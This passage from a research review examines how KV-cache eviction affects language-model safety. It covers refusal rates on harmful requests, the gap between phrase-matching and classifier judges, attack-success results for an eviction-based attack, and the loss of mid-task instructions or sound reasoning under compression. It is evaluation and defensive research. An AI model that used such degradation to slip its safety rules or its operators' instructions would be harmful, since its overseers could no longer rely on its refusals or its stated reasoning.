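Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* that phrase matching can be misleading when cache entries are evicted. They gave Qwen2.5-3B 200 harmful requests, each after a safety instruction and 2,048 tokens of neutral filler. After prefill, the server kept either the whole cache or only the first four tokens and the last 30%. Several judges scored the same replies.

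| Measure | Full cache | 30% of the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, by phrase matching | 98.0% | 80.5% |
| Refusals, by the HarmBench classifier | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Refusals, by a small Llama judge | 95.0% | 95.5% |
| Accuracy on 100 mathematics questions | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The model lost more than a sixth of its refusals according to phrase matching, but none according to either learned judge. A human annotator read 56 replies on which phrase matching and the classifier disagreed, and agreed with the classifier on 53. Most of these replies were *soft refusals*, in which the model withholds the harmful help without using a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". A second person labelled 30 of the replies and agreed with the first on 28.

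The human labels are convincing but cover less than they might seem to. The percentages in the table allow at most 46 disagreements, so at least ten of the 56 must come from other runs. The annotator also read only disputed replies, so any harmful reply that both phrase matching and the classifier counted as a refusal would have gone unnoticed. (Kadadekar's manual review of batching flips had the same limitation.)

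The gap between phrase matching and the classifier appeared only under some conditions. The next table shows how many percentage points the refusal rate fell when the server kept 30% of the cache. A negative number means the rate rose.

| Condition | Fall by phrase matching | Fall by classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 17.5 | −0.5 |
| No filler | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 512 tokens of filler | 3.0 | 1.0 |
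| SnapKV instead of a sliding window | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| No system prompt | 20.0 | 2.0 |
| Same model with 4-bit weights | 11.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with 4-bit weights | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B with 4-bit weights | 57.0 | 0.0 |
| Official HarmBench requests | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The gap disappeared without filler and also under SnapKV, and it was small with short filler or with the larger Qwen model. It remained when there was no system prompt, so losing the safety instruction can't be the main cause. Protecting more of the opening tokens helped somewhat. The refusal rate, measured by phrase matching, rose from 80.5% with four protected tokens to 87.5% with 64, but was no higher with 128.

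On the official HarmBench requests, the refusal rate measured by the classifier fell from 97.0% to 92.5%, so the number of requests the model did not refuse rose from 6 to 15 out of 200. The paper presents this as a case where the judges agree, but it deserves more attention because it is also the study's best sign of a real loss of safety. The drop could still be chance, since its p-value was 0.035 and it was one of nine comparisons.

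The Llama result needs caution for a different reason: the classifier counted every reply as a refusal, although more than half had lost their refusal phrases. If eviction had garbled some of the replies, a classifier that checks for harmful help would still have counted them as refusals. The mathematics check can't rule this out for Llama because it was run on the small Qwen model.

### Which findings depend on phrase matching

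All of AnchorKV's attack success rates depend on phrase matching. Soft refusals could produce a rise as large as the one from 29.9% to 63.2%, since phrase matching alone showed losses of up to 57 points in the experiments by Chen, Zhou and colleagues. The rise may still be real, because FastKV selects tokens by attention, as SnapKV does, and SnapKV caused no loss of refusal phrases. The repair's measured success also depends on phrase matching, so a penalty that only restored the words "I cannot" would appear to make the model safer. Rescoring the existing replies with a learned judge would resolve much of this uncertainty.

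Kadadekar's main tests of speculative decoding and batching also relied on phrase patterns, but the exact-text comparisons did not. For quantized caches, Xu and colleagues used a trained classifier and some human labels, so soft refusals are less likely to explain the collapse they found. The leakage results don't depend on refusal phrases, because they measure how much of the secret text appears in the reply. Chen, Geh and colleagues also repeated them with a judge model.

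The two groups also exposed the harmful request to different amounts of loss. In the test by Chen, Zhou and colleagues, the last 30% of the prompt came to more than 600 tokens, so the request at the end stayed intact. Their result shows that a model can refuse without most of the context before the request, but they didn't test the loss of harmful words that Ni and Lao describe. An attack that spreads the request through a long prompt would be a harder test for a sliding window.

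### Eviction during long reasoning

A reasoning model can start with a prompt of 200 tokens and write 10,000 more before it answers, so the server has to evict cache entries repeatedly during its reasoning. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Random Attention*, found that the score used to choose which entries to evict matters surprisingly little, provided that the server never deletes the prompt's entries. The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems when each method kept about a quarter of the entries. With its full cache, the model scored 93.9%.

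| Method | Prompt not protected | Whole prompt protected |
|---|---|---|
| Recent tokens only | 24.6% | 84.3% |
| Random choice | 45.9% | 87.4% |
| SnapKV | 70.3% | 82.9% |
| R-KV, which also avoids keeping duplicates | 81.0% | 81.2% |

When the prompt was protected from deletion, deleting cache entries at random worked better than either scoring method. The model repeats information it is still using as it works, so another copy usually survives. Each attention head also keeps its own selection of entries. When the researchers planted a fact in the reasoning and let only one head keep it, the model recalled it at most 3% of the time. Recall rose to 60% when two heads kept the fact and 99% when all eight did.

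Garcia (2026), in *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need*, reached a similar conclusion for answering questions about documents. Seven methods produced almost useless answers when nothing protected the two ends of the prompt. Reserving 10% of the cache for each end restored 69% to 90% of the original quality across seven models, but this would not protect a safety rule in the middle of a long prompt.

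Information that appears only once, after the prompt, is especially vulnerable to eviction. Wang, Qiu and colleagues stated a passcode once and asked for it after 57 rounds of eviction. The model never recalled it with random deletion, recalled it in 0.4% of cases with SnapKV, and in 83.6% with R-KV. A user who tells an agent halfway through a task not to delete any files is giving it this kind of information. Protecting the original prompt would not preserve that instruction, and good average accuracy in mathematics would not reveal its loss. Protecting long prompts also uses a lot of the cache, up to half of it for the longest prompts in the programming tests.

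Eviction can also make a model think for longer. *Fewer Tokens, Smaller Cache* (2026) reports that with R-KV at a quarter of the cache, average answer length grew by 39% on one DeepSeek model and 79% on another. In *AbridgeKV* (2026), R-KV lengthened answers by 40% to 69%, so each problem took longer than with the full cache. Some models get stuck in repetitive loops, which *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models* (2026) traces to the deletion of a few entries with unusually large value vectors. Its method protects those entries. *KV-Rescue* (Cheong, Lim and colleagues, 2026) instead has a small model with a full cache write some of the reasoning steps. This recovered 87% of the accuracy lost under very heavy eviction, but the operator has to run a second model.

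Compressing the cache can also damage a model's written reasoning while leaving its answer correct. In *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?*, Ai, He and Guo (2026) had Qwen3-8B reason with a full cache, then compressed the cache for that reasoning to 256 tokens before the model wrote its final answer. On competition mathematics, the best eviction methods still produced many correct answers, but most of these came with an invalid or incomplete derivation. KIVI, which stores every token in 2 bits, gave results close to those of the full cache, so deleting parts of the reasoning did more harm here than storing all of it imprecisely.

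This effect is less evident when eviction runs throughout generation, as it would on a real server. On 30 competition problems, SnapKV reduced accuracy from 57% to 27%, but all eight of its correct answers had sound reasoning, compared with 15 of 17 with the full cache. The damage from eviction in that test was visible as wrong answers. Hidden damage, where the answer is correct but the reasoning is unsound, matters most to an operator who compresses finished reasoning before the model writes its reply and relies on the explanation in that reply to check whether the model followed its safety rules.
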